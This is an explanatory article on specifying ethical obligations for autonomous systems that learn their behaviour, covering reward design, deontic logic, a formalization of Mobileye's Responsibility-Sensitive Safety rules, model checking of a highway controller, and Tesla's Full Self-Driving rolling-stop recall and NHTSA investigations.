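# Specifying ethical obligations for autonomous systems that learn their behaviour

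## Missions, obligations and learned behaviour

An autonomous system's mission is the task it has to finish, such as carrying medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward or driving a passenger to an address. People also expect the system to behave in certain ways while it carries out that task. Nurses expect a delivery robot to stay out of an emergency team's way and keep patients' names off its screen, and other drivers expect a self-driving car to give way. These expectations are obligations, which are requirements on how a system pursues its mission that still apply when the system violates them. Norms are the social, legal and ethical rules that state obligations, prohibitions or permissions.

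Two computer scientists from Oregon State University distinguish a machine's obligations from its mission in their work. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, treat obligations as constraints on how the machine achieves its mission, which the machine might violate. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a car that tries to obey stop signs but runs one because its brakes have failed. The rule still applies, so the car has broken it. He also cites Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people but don't give it a specific task, such as reaching a destination or making a delivery.

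A designer can draw the line between mission and obligation in more than one place. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a car's mission as getting from A to B without collisions, which makes collision avoidance part of the mission. But the rules they write as obligations, taken from an industry proposal called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, are also meant to prevent collisions. This does little harm as long as people can state the requirement and check it separately from the task.

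A robot's obligations are requirements that people place on it, much as a building code places requirements on a staircase. Using the word does not assume that the robot is a moral agent or settle any dispute in moral theory. In their 2022 follow-up, *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas decline to commit to an ethical framework, even though their logic has "utilitarianism" in its name. The name refers only to how the logic scores possible futures.

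### How a system learns its behaviour

A programmer could write a line of code that keeps the robot out of bedrooms after ten at night, and an inspector could later find that line. A system that learns its behaviour has no such line; it has a policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation. In the general case, a policy gives every available action a probability in each situation. It is often a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted during training.

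One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the learner receives a number, the reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) define the utility of a run, G, as the sum of its rewards, and the score of a policy π as its expected utility, J(π) = E[G]. Training searches for the policy with the highest score. Because it optimises nothing else, the rewards have to reflect everything the designer cares about.

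The usual mathematical model of the learner and its surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For the hospital robot, the states might be its possible positions together with whether it is still carrying the medicine, and the actions might be its possible moves. The outcome of a move is uncertain because a wheel may slip or a trolley may block the way, so the transition probabilities give the chance that each action leads to each next state.

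Other systems learn from examples. An engineer records human drivers and trains a policy to act as they did in similar situations. In a variant called inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm infers a reward under which the recorded behaviour would score well, then trains on that reward. A car can learn traffic rules this way without anyone writing them down. But according to Shea-Blymyer, the designer has no direct way to enforce a particular norm and no clear way to predict how a change in the training data will change the norms the system follows.

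### Values stored as numbers

Even when a designer writes the reward by hand, the values in it are hard to read. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) describes a car whose reward combines penalties for coming too near obstacles, departing from the desired speed, and needlessly changing lanes, accelerating or braking. The researchers chose the weights 1, 0.5, 20, 0.01 and 0.01 by trial and error. Nobody could tell from those five figures how much room the car will leave a cyclist. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call the numbers in such models "opaque and difficult to interpret", and for a large model that seems fair. The weights also don't control the car directly, since on the road it follows the policy that training produced from them.

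A check by Knox and colleagues suggests that the people who choose the numbers in a reward function can misjudge them too. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to compare the utility of staying parked with that of driving well until crashing halfway to the destination. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the drive that ended in a crash higher.

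They then worked out how much crashing each reward function would tolerate. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, with a crash as the only alternative. Driving and staying parked score the same when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Solving for p gives the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same expected reward. For all nine reward functions, that rate was at least as high as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The reward functions came from research projects, one of them set in a racing video game, so the result does not describe cars on sale. It does show that weights that look reasonable can produce a preference no designer would put in writing. All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had tuned them by trial and error.

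### One reward for the mission and the obligations

A reward is a single number, so a driving reward has to combine progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel use and passenger comfort. The system will therefore violate an obligation whenever doing so gains more reward from the mission than the violation subtracts.

An invented example shows the effect. A robot can reach the ward in 6 steps through a room of sleeping patients, or in 11 steps around it. The designer wants the robot to keep out of the room. Each step adds 1 to a total penalty that the robot minimises, and entering the room adds a further penalty. The short route then totals 6 plus the entry penalty and the long route totals 11, so the robot avoids the room only if the entry penalty exceeds 5. The designer sets it at 10, which seems ample, and in tests the robot takes the long route every time.

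Then an urgent delivery comes in, and the deduction for each step rises to 3 points to make the robot hurry. The long route now loses 33 points and the short one loses 18 plus the penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed 15 for the long route to score higher.

| Penalty of 10 for entering | Short route, through the room | Long route | Route the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 1 per step | 6 + 10 = 16 | 11 | Long |
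| Urgent day, 3 per step | 18 + 10 = 28 | 33 | Short |

Nobody at the hospital decided that an urgent delivery justifies disturbing the patients, though perhaps it does. The long route is 5 steps longer, so the robot keeps out of the room when the penalty exceeds 5 times the cost of a step. A penalty of 10 therefore amounts to the rule "stay out unless a step costs more than 2", which is not written in any document. The rule also depends on the floor plan, so if building work stretches the long route to 17 steps, the robot goes through the room on an ordinary day as well.

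Setting the penalty at 1,000 would settle this case, but heavy penalties can cause other problems. Knox and colleagues consider the worry that a learner under a severe collision penalty will correctly learn that it drives too badly to be on the road, and so will never move or improve. They think designers can avoid this by giving the learner a better starting policy, or by setting the penalty low at first and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

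Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise fixed penalties in machine learning more generally. A penalty sets how much task performance may be traded for the requirement, but not the level that the requirement must reach. Suppose the hospital in the illustration would accept one trip in ten through the room. With a penalty below 5 the robot enters on every ordinary trip, and with a penalty above 5 it never does. At exactly 5 all mixtures of the two routes score the same, so no penalty makes one trip in ten score higher than every other mixture. Ramirez and colleagues also construct a problem in which every penalty either leaves the requirement violated or overshoots it and makes task performance much worse.

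Ramirez and colleagues would have designers state each requirement as a constraint, with its required level, and let the training method find the weights. In the simplest version, the weight on a requirement rises while the system violates it and falls when the system meets it with a margin. This makes it easier to hold a developer to account, because relaxing a stated level is a visible change, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. They do not recommend constraints for everything, since penalties may suit mere preferences better, constrained problems can be hard to solve, and a system that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also separate missions from obligations. They leave a delivery drone's mission in its reward and state its obligation as a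 logical formula.

### Words without a measurement

Even when an obligation is separate from the reward, the designer must still specify what it requires, and norms often use words that have no set measure. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard for self-driving cars by reference to "careful and competent" human drivers. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's June 2026 consultation on draft principles for applying the Act, reported that an earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Members of the public who discussed the phrase in workshops often found it somewhat ambiguous, and they tended to explain it by describing behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, more than by citing statistics.

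The draft also builds its principles from behaviours rather than numerical targets. Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK welcomes the use of behaviours but asks for further guidance on how to apply the principles. Behavioural principles suit an examiner, who can watch a car and judge whether it anticipates hazards. They are less useful for training, because a reward function needs a number for anticipation.

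Researchers have supplied such numbers for some traffic rules, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, shows how much judgement this takes. German law requires a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead. Maierhofer and colleagues made this measurable with the help of legal experts, court rulings and a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h. The survey also mentions a two-second threshold, or about 56 metres at the same speed. Either figure is defensible, but a car following at 53 metres would meet the first and violate the second.

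Yu and colleagues took thresholds from records of human driving, including hundreds of lane changes. The survey likens this to the way courts judge what is reasonable. A drawback of this approach is that it ties the obligation to what drivers habitually do, even where the habit is bad.

### What "ought" adds

Stating obligations in logic requires a language that keeps "ought" apart from some close neighbours. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas separate four sentences about a car:

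- The car *will* change lanes. This is a claim about what happens, and a skid on a slippery patch could make it true.
- The car *can* change lanes. It has the ability, whether or not it ever uses it.
- The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes. The action it chooses guarantees the lane change, however the rest of the traffic behaves.
- The car *ought* to change lanes. It may nevertheless fail to.

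No two of these are equivalent. There is some disagreement about whether "ought" implies "can". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas designed their 2022 logic so that a system has an obligation only if it is able to meet it, because obligations it cannot meet seem unfair. In his survey, Shea-Blymyer counts the same feature as a flaw in an earlier logic, because people reason sensibly about norms they cannot satisfy.

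Engineers who verify machines mathematically have well-developed logics of necessity, but the necessity operator in these logics does not express obligation. "Necessarily p", which can mean that p holds at every future moment, implies p. If "obligatory p" also implied p, every obligatory thing would happen, yet cars do run stop signs. Suppose "the car ought to stop at the stop sign" were written as "necessarily, the car stops". If the car then failed to stop, the formula would contradict the facts. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so nobody could use the formula to work out what the car should do next.

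Deontic logic, the family of logics for obligation, permission and prohibition, omits the law that whatever is obligatory is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), it became a full branch of symbolic logic with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951, after an isolated attempt by Ernst Mally in 1926. In the standard version, p is obligatory if p is true in every acceptable world, meaning every way things could go in which all obligations are met. The actual world need not be acceptable, so obligations can be violated.

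Permission can then be defined in terms of obligation. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. Philosophers contest these definitions, but they are widely used. In practice, they mean that a system may do anything that no obligation rules out, even if no one explicitly granted permission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a self-driving car that is permitted in this way to put others at risk in order to reduce the risk to its own passengers. People driving nearby would want to know about such a permission, and so would the car's designers, who could not otherwise tell whether it was intended or a side effect.

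A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that takes effect because the system has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a promise to help a friend on Friday. You ought to keep the promise, and if you do not, you ought to apologise on Saturday. Standard deontic logic handles this ordinary pair of rules badly because it considers only acceptable worlds, and in all of those you kept the promise. Shea-Blymyer describes a remedy, a conditional form of obligation that compares only the futures in which the condition holds. The hospital robot's best futures are those in which it stays out of the sleeping patients' room. Once it has gone in, the comparison covers only futures that include the entry, and among those a quiet crossing ranks above a noisy one. The penalty of 10 in the illustration cannot produce this ranking,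 because the robot incurs it at the door and then earns the same reward whether it crosses quietly or noisily.

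## Self-driving cars: Mobileye's safety rules in a logic of obligation

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has tried to turn the general duty to drive carefully into rules that a computer can check, which it calls Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later rewrote several of the rules in a logic of obligation to see what they imply, and found that some of the implications are unwelcome.

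### What Mobileye proposed

Tort law requires drivers to take reasonable care but puts no figure on it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a mathematical interpretation of that duty. It starts from five rules:

1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not be reckless when cutting in.
3. Treat right-of-way as something other drivers give you, never as something you take.
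4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The three researchers wanted people to recognise this as what the law already means, engineers to be able to prove that a car complies, and cars to drive briskly. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would be careful, but it would hold up traffic in most places. *Digitizing the Social Contract for Safer Roads* (2019), an editorial from Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, presents RSS as a digital version of drivers' unwritten agreement, which lacks exact definitions and is nearly impossible to enforce.

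Mobileye developed its rules partly because road testing cannot settle whether a car is safe enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing by road testing alone that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

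The rule about running into someone from behind shows how RSS turns words into numbers. The rear car must leave enough room to stop even if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. If the rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed w, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate before it responds, b is the least it must brake afterwards, and B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car. The first two terms give the distance it covers before responding, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

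Suppose, for illustration, that both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ at half a second, a at 2 m/s² and b at 5 m/s². If the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the gap must be about 29 metres. The gap rises to about 34 metres if the front car might brake at 10 m/s², and to about 54 metres if it might stop dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the real values, because cautious assumptions about other drivers slow traffic, while generous ones will be wrong more often.

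When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response, which means braking at b or harder, after its response time, until the gap is safe again. Similar definitions cover sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone responded properly, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a separate proof for motion along the lane, carried out with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

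RSS does not depend on how a car chooses its actions, so it can constrain a learned policy. The 2017 proposal describes driving as a reinforcement learning problem, with rewards for things like the right speed, the right route and a comfortable ride. The RSS limits restrict the commands the policy may issue. They are meant for extreme cases, and the researchers hope a good policy will rarely reach them. The limits avoid the trade-off in the hospital robot's penalty, because a car may not take a shorter gap than they allow, no matter how much reward that would earn.

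RSS is still part of Mobileye's technology. In 2026 the company's *AV Safety* page listed it beside Mobileye's chips and mapping system. A news item on the page, dated 6 May, reported that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had certified Mobileye's safety approach for SAE Level 4, which covers cars that drive themselves without human backup under defined conditions. In June, according to Mobileye's *Autonomous Driving* page, the company announced plans for a robotaxi business. A certificate for one company's approach falls short of Mobileye's 2017 ambition, which was a safety model that regulators and the whole industry would share.

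### From a tree of futures to an obligation

The RSS formulas specify how hard to brake, but they contain no operator for "ought", so nobody can use them to work out what one obligation implies about another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas supplied one by adopting Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a logic that the philosopher John Horty set out in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*.

The logic represents possible futures as a tree. Each point where the future may branch is called a moment, and each complete path through the tree is called a history. In the invented tree below, a car is following a van. The car can drop back, keep its current safe gap or move closer, and the van either drives on or brakes hard. The number after each history is its value (higher is better).

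```

value
        ┌─ drop back ─┬─ h1: van drives on       8
        │             └─ h2: van brakes hard     6
        │
now ────┼─ hold gap ──┬─ h3: van drives on       9
        │             └─ h4: van brakes hard     5
        │
        └─ close up ──┬─ h5: van drives on       4
                      └─ h6: van brakes hard     0  (crash)
```

An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the car has taken it, so dropping back is the set {h1, h2}. The car sees to it that A if A is true on every history in the action it takes. It therefore sees to it that there is no crash if it drops back, but not if it closes up, because there is a crash on h6. Nor does it see to it that there *is* a crash by closing up, because on h5 the van drives on and there is no crash.

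Horty also has a stricter operator for deliberately seeing to it that A, which adds the condition that A must be false on at least one history open to the agent. A car cannot deliberately see to it that the sun rises, because the sun rises on every history open to the car.

The car's obligations depend on how its actions compare in each of two cases, the van driving on and the van braking. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Dropping back dominates closing up because it scores 8 against 4 if the van drives on, and 6 against 0 if the van brakes. Neither dropping back nor holding the gap dominates the other, because holding the gap is better if the van drives on and worse if it brakes. The optimal actions are those that no other action dominates, here dropping back and holding the gap.

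By definition, the car ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. In this tree the car ought to keep a safe gap, because it does so on h1, h2, h3 and h4. It is permitted to drop back, since nothing it ought to do rules that out, but it has no obligation to, since holding the gap is also optimal.

Under this definition, anything that all the best histories have in common is an obligation. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) give the example of a limit on the motor's energy use. If the limit happens to hold on all the best histories, the car ought to respect it, even if nobody thought about energy when choosing the values.

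Dominance also doesn't depend on how likely each case is. Suppose closing up saves so much time that h5 is worth 10. Closing up then does better than either alternative when the van drives on, so nothing dominates it and it becomes optimal. The car no longer has an obligation to keep a safe gap, even though closing up still ends in a crash whenever the van brakes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added probabilities to a later version of the logic.

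### Writing the rules as formulas

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found two ways to write the rule about running into someone from behind. Under the first, which concerns the outcome, the car ought to see to it that it does not collide with the car ahead. Under the second, which concerns restraint, the car ought to see to it that it does not deliberately bring about such a collision.

The two versions differ when a crash is unavoidable. No action can then guarantee that there is no collision, so the outcome version no longer applies. The restraint version still applies, and the car meets it automatically, because nobody can deliberately bring about something that will happen anyway. In 2020 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas said the opposite, that the outcome version remains in force as an impossible demand. Their 2021 account, given above, is the one that follows from the definition.

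Neither version captures what Mobileye meant. Over a long journey, almost no action guarantees that there will be no collision, since that depends on other drivers, so a car would rarely have the outcome obligation. Restraint is too easy to satisfy: in the tree above, a car that closes up on the van satisfies it because the van might drive on. Mobileye's own formula rules out tailgating because it requires a gap, which the car can control whatever the van does next.

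The rule against reckless cutting in becomes an obligation to see to it that every cut-in is non-reckless. This obligation doesn't define "reckless". Mobileye's distance formulas could provide a definition, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep speeds and distances out of their own formulas because they want conclusions that don't depend on how a particular car moves.

Right-of-way was harder. Their first attempt defined taking the right-of-way as driving through the disputed stretch of road without everyone else having given way. Each car then ought to see to it that it does not do this, which amounts to the following:

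*Either the car does not drive through, or everyone else gives way.*

Suppose the car is skidding on a wet road and will drive through no matter what it does. "The car does not drive through" is then false on every history. The optimal histories can satisfy the either-or only if everyone else gives way, so the skidding car ought to see to it that they all do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this unreasonable because the car has no control over the other drivers.

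They replaced it with an obligation on each car to see to it that, at all times, if it has not been granted right-of-way, it does not proceed. The same argument applies to this version, though it sounds more modest. "If not granted, do not proceed" is logically equivalent to "either granted or not proceeding", so a skidding car that has this obligation ought to see to it that it is granted right-of-way. Both versions remain tenable because in Horty's logic an agent never has an obligation it cannot meet. If the car has no means of making others yield, the obligation lapses during the skid.

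Four cars waiting at a crossroads for ever would also satisfy a ban on taking the right-of-way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added a group obligation that the cars together ought to see to it that one of them, whichever they choose, is granted right-of-way.

Mobileye's wish for brisk driving is not one of its original five rules, but the formalization adds it as a sixth. The 2020 version made it an obligation, under which a car that wants to change lanes ought to refrain from deliberately waiting for the other driver to make room. The 2021 version made it a permission, so the car may refrain from waiting but does nothing wrong if it waits. This seems closer to Mobileye's intention, which was to keep its rules from forcing cars to be timid. But the permission is hard to combine with the right-of-way rule. A car that never proceeds until it has been granted right-of-way is already waiting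 for the other driver in nearly every case, which leaves few cases where the permission could apply.

### Accidents between other cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious criticism of RSS is that it lets a self-driving car help cause accidents between other people. Under RSS, the car calculates a proper response to each nearby vehicle separately, then obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this to mean that the car doesn't have to avoid contributing to an accident between two other vehicles. But if the car keeps braking for no reason, the driver behind may brake too and eventually be hit by a third driver. The car may also cut suddenly across two lanes and startle someone into a collision.

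Their argument has four steps:

1. To facilitate an accident is to deliberately see to it that the accident happens.
2. To refrain from facilitating it is to deliberately see to it that one does not facilitate it.
3. Under RSS, it is acceptable for the car to refrain from refraining.
4. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it. RSS therefore accepts that the car facilitates the accident.

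The equivalence in step 4 is a theorem, so any weakness must lie in the earlier steps.

Step 3 rests on two remarks about calculation in the 2017 proposal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain there that working in pairs never gives a car contradictory instructions. Their remarks show that RSS has no rule against causing a crash between strangers, but they do not say that causing one is acceptable. Concluding that it is permitted requires the further assumption that a car may do whatever RSS does not forbid.

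In Horty's logic, permissions depend on the values of the histories as well as on the rules. If a designer gave a low value to every history in which other cars crash, the car might well be obliged to avoid facilitating such crashes when it could, while still complying with every RSS rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe their aim as setting minimal requirements, which leaves room for further obligations. But they define a vehicle as responsible for an accident only if it failed to respond properly. A manufacturer would probably rely on that definition to defend itself after a crash, and a court could treat the absence of a rule much like a permission.

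Step 1 is a problem because seeing to something means guaranteeing it. A car that brakes repeatedly does not guarantee a pile-up, because the drivers behind may have left enough room. It therefore does not see to the accident in the formal sense, and the theorem does not apply. Neither of the everyday examples that motivate the argument fits the formula meant to represent them.

RSS also prevents more of these accidents than the argument implies. A front car must not brake harder than the agreed maximum while the gap behind it is unsafe. A sudden move across two lanes may well break the rule against reckless cutting in. Braking within the limit causes a collision only if a driver behind has already broken the rules by not keeping a safe distance.

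Many human drivers do break these rules, so a simpler form of the objection still holds. A self-driving car that brakes for no reason in front of a line of tailgaters can cause a crash without violating any RSS formula. The wording of Mobileye's fifth rule, about avoiding accidents when possible, seems to cover this case, but the rule's formal definition concerns only dangerous situations between the car itself and another road user. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left that rule out as too vague to formalise, so they did not examine the difference between the wording and the definition.

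The 2017 proposal contains a related case. A car follows another at a safe distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the follower crashes into that vehicle. The leading car broke the rules by not responding properly to the stationary vehicle, but it was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised that a third car can contribute to a crash in this way, but they write that it is not clear whether anyone can blame that car.

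*Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) answered early questions about RSS, but it appeared more than two years before Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published this objection. The original proposal gives a reason for considering cars two at a time that could serve as a reply. Suppose RSS also required a car to speed up a little when someone approached fast from behind. If the car ahead then braked, the car in the middle would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Resolving such conflicts would require considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof. This explains why Mobileye left out duties towards third parties, though a narrow rule against needless braking would not obviously create the same conflict.

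### When an obligation disappears

A car's obligations can change unexpectedly as it drives. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that if the car ought now to see to it that something is true at the next moment, it may no longer have that obligation when that moment comes if it acts badly in between.

Suppose a car on a motorway can move into the exit lane now and leave smoothly, for a value of 10, or stay in the fast lane. If it stays, a moment later it can either cut across the traffic to the exit, for a value of 2, or drive on to the next junction, for a value of 5. At the start, moving over is the only optimal action, so the car ought to see to it that at the next moment it is on course to take the exit. Suppose it stays in the fast lane instead. The logic now compares only the histories that are still possible, and driving on is the better of these. The car is no longer obliged to take the exit,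 although it still could.

For a missed exit that is the right result, since the car shouldn't swerve across three lanes to reach it. Other obligations should persist after a missed chance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of someone who ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and who therefore ought to go tomorrow if they don't go today. The logic guarantees this only if the values are set so that, whenever today's chance has passed and tomorrow's is still available, every optimal action includes visiting tomorrow. A designer who wants a robot to make up for missed duties therefore has to build that into the values.

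They also prove that obligations do carry over if the agent acts optimally. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an optimal action guarantees whatever the agent ought to bring about. Once the car has taken that action, every remaining history leads to that outcome, so the car inherits an obligation it can no longer violate.

Bad behaviour can create obligations as well as end them. In the 2020 paper, a car is stuck behind a slower one and could overtake by using the oncoming lane. Overtaking risks a head-on collision, so any way of doing it is worse than staying behind, and the car ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining histories are those in which it gets back quickly, so it now ought to return to its lane within two time steps. This contrary-to-duty obligation follows from the values, without a separate rule for cars in the oncoming lane.

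### Checking a highway controller

Nobody can draw the full tree for a real controller, because its histories never end. Engineers usually describe a controller as an automaton, a diagram of states joined by possible transitions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give each transition a number, called a weight. They then use a rule to combine the weights along a history into its value. For example, if each weight is the time left before a possible collision, a history's value could be the shortest time along it.

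They then wrote a model checker, a program that decides whether a model satisfies a formula. Theirs tests whether the controller has an obligation, not whether it fulfils that obligation. For each action available at the start, the program finds the highest and lowest values that can follow. It discards an action if its best result is below another action's worst. It then passes the remaining actions to an existing model checker, nuXmv, which tests whether all the histories that begin with them satisfy the formula.

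Comparing ranges is quick, but it can miss obligations when the model treats other drivers' choices as mere uncertainty. Suppose that in the van example h5 is worth 7 instead of 4. Dropping back is still better whatever the van does, so by Horty's definition the car still ought to keep a safe gap. But the value of closing up now ranges from 0 to 7, and the value of dropping back from 6 to 8. Because these ranges overlap, a program that compares only ranges would still count closing up as optimal and would not report the obligation to keep a safe gap.

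The test case was a controller that Alain Girault published in 2004 for joining and leaving an automated highway. Girault had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses it. In the automaton, a car without the controller can hit the controlled car in every state except the one in which the controlled car has given up on entering. The controller passed all three checks of its mission: it can get onto the highway, it can reach the exit lane within four time steps, and it has at least one future without a collision.

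The controller failed the check for an obligation never to collide in every state except the one where it stays off the highway. No action of its own can guarantee that nobody will hit it, so the logic gives it no obligation to avoid being hit. The failure therefore does not mean that the controller is indifferent to crashes. The check failed even on the condition that no collision ever happens, because avoiding one still takes both drivers. Mobileye handles this difficulty by limiting what a car has to expect from others, such as how hard they will brake. Horty's logic covers everything that other drivers could do in the model, so an engineer has to build any such limits into the model.

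Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did something like this in a second version. They added another car that normally avoids collisions, so a crash happens only if the controlled car refuses to yield and the other driver is aggressive. They also tried two sets of weights. The table gives the results as the car passes a highway entrance.

| | Original controller | Second car, weights favour yielding | Second car, weights favour not yielding |
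|---|---|---|---|
| Ought to avoid a collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| May refrain from deliberately waiting for right-of-way | Yes | No | Yes |
| May deliberately push in | No | No | Yes |

The "yes" for the original controller in the second row is vacuous. From that state, the car waits for right-of-way whichever action it takes, so its waiting never counts as deliberate. Someone who read only the checker's answer might think the controller was free to drive assertively.

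The last two columns, which describe the same automaton with different weights, are more useful. The change in weights permits the car to push in and removes its obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. An engineer would have had trouble predicting this from the weights alone. The checker's output describes the effect in sentences that a regulator could read and object to.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also imagined that the car was an ambulance, which sometimes has to leave the highway early. The original controller was permitted to reach the exit lane within four time steps. In the second version, they set the weights so that the best course after a polite merge was to keep cruising politely for at least one more step. The ambulance could then lose its permission to leave early, even when the exit was within reach. They call this an ethically difficult position, because requiring defensive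 driving had removed a permission the ambulance might need in an emergency.

These results all come from a small automaton whose weights the two researchers chose themselves, partly to show such effects. They suggest that a program might next adjust the weights automatically until a system has the obligations its designers want.

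## Self-driving cars trained on driving data, and traffic law

Girault's highway controller is small enough for a program to search in full. Nobody can do that with the software in a commercial self-driving car, and the companies publish little of it, so much of what outsiders know about which traffic laws the software follows comes from recall notices, citations and video. The most complete records in the United States concern Tesla and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

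### A rule that someone wrote

In October 2020 Tesla sent an update to a small group of drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. It let their cars roll through certain stop signs without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this "rolling stop":

1. The function is on in the car's FSD settings.
2. The car is approaching an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign.
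3. It is travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The software detects no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
6. Visibility is sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction has a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If all seven conditions held, the car went through at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph. If any failed, it came to a complete stop. Tesla estimated that 100% of the 53,822 recalled cars had the defect, which makes sense, since the software was doing what its designers intended.

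Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, maintained that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The conditions describe a fairly cautious driver, but a regulator could use them to see what the car would do, and object to it, without watching one at a junction. They leave a few gaps, because the report gives no figure for "relevant" or "sufficient".

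### A habit that nobody wrote

In an end-to-end system, one neural network takes in sensor data and produces the car's path or its steering and speed. Engineers train the whole network at once, often to reproduce recorded human driving. Tesla moved toward this design after the recall. The company described its city driving software in the release notes for FSD version 12, which reached customers in 2024, as a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips, replacing more than 300,000 lines of code.

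An invented example shows how such a network could pick up the rolling stop. Suppose engineers record 100 approaches to quiet all-way stops, in which 80 drivers roll through at 3 mph and 20 stop. Training adjusts the network to shrink the difference between its speed and the drivers' speeds. If the measure is the squared difference, and nothing in the video separates the two groups, the best answer is the average:

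0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 mph.

The car then never stops completely, although one in five drivers did. A network that outputs probabilities would roll through about four out of five times.

The video usually shows some difference between the situations where drivers roll and those where they stop. Drivers may roll when the crossing is empty and stop when a pedestrian is waiting, and the network can learn that too. It could learn something close to Tesla's seven conditions, spread over a vast number of weights, or a condition that no engineer would have approved, such as rolling more readily after dark, and the settings menu has no switch for either.

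Engineers could also remove examples of drivers rolling through stop signs from the training data, penalise rolling during training, or add a written rule that overrides the network at stop signs. Removing the examples is the least certain remedy, because only testing can show whether the habit has gone. The override is the easiest to inspect, but it works only for habits that somebody has already noticed.

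### Tesla's red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and nobody killed.

Most of the reports concern cars that went through red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In six cases a Tesla drove into a junction on red and hit another vehicle, and at least some of the cars appear to have stopped at the light first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but it is unclear whether other junctions have the same problem.

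FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA is therefore asking, in particular, whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that an attentive driver has no time to intervene.

By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Its letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), added railway crossings to the investigation and asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to cover what the software perceived and planned. Investigators could use this to tell whether a car had misread a red light or had identified it correctly and driven through it.

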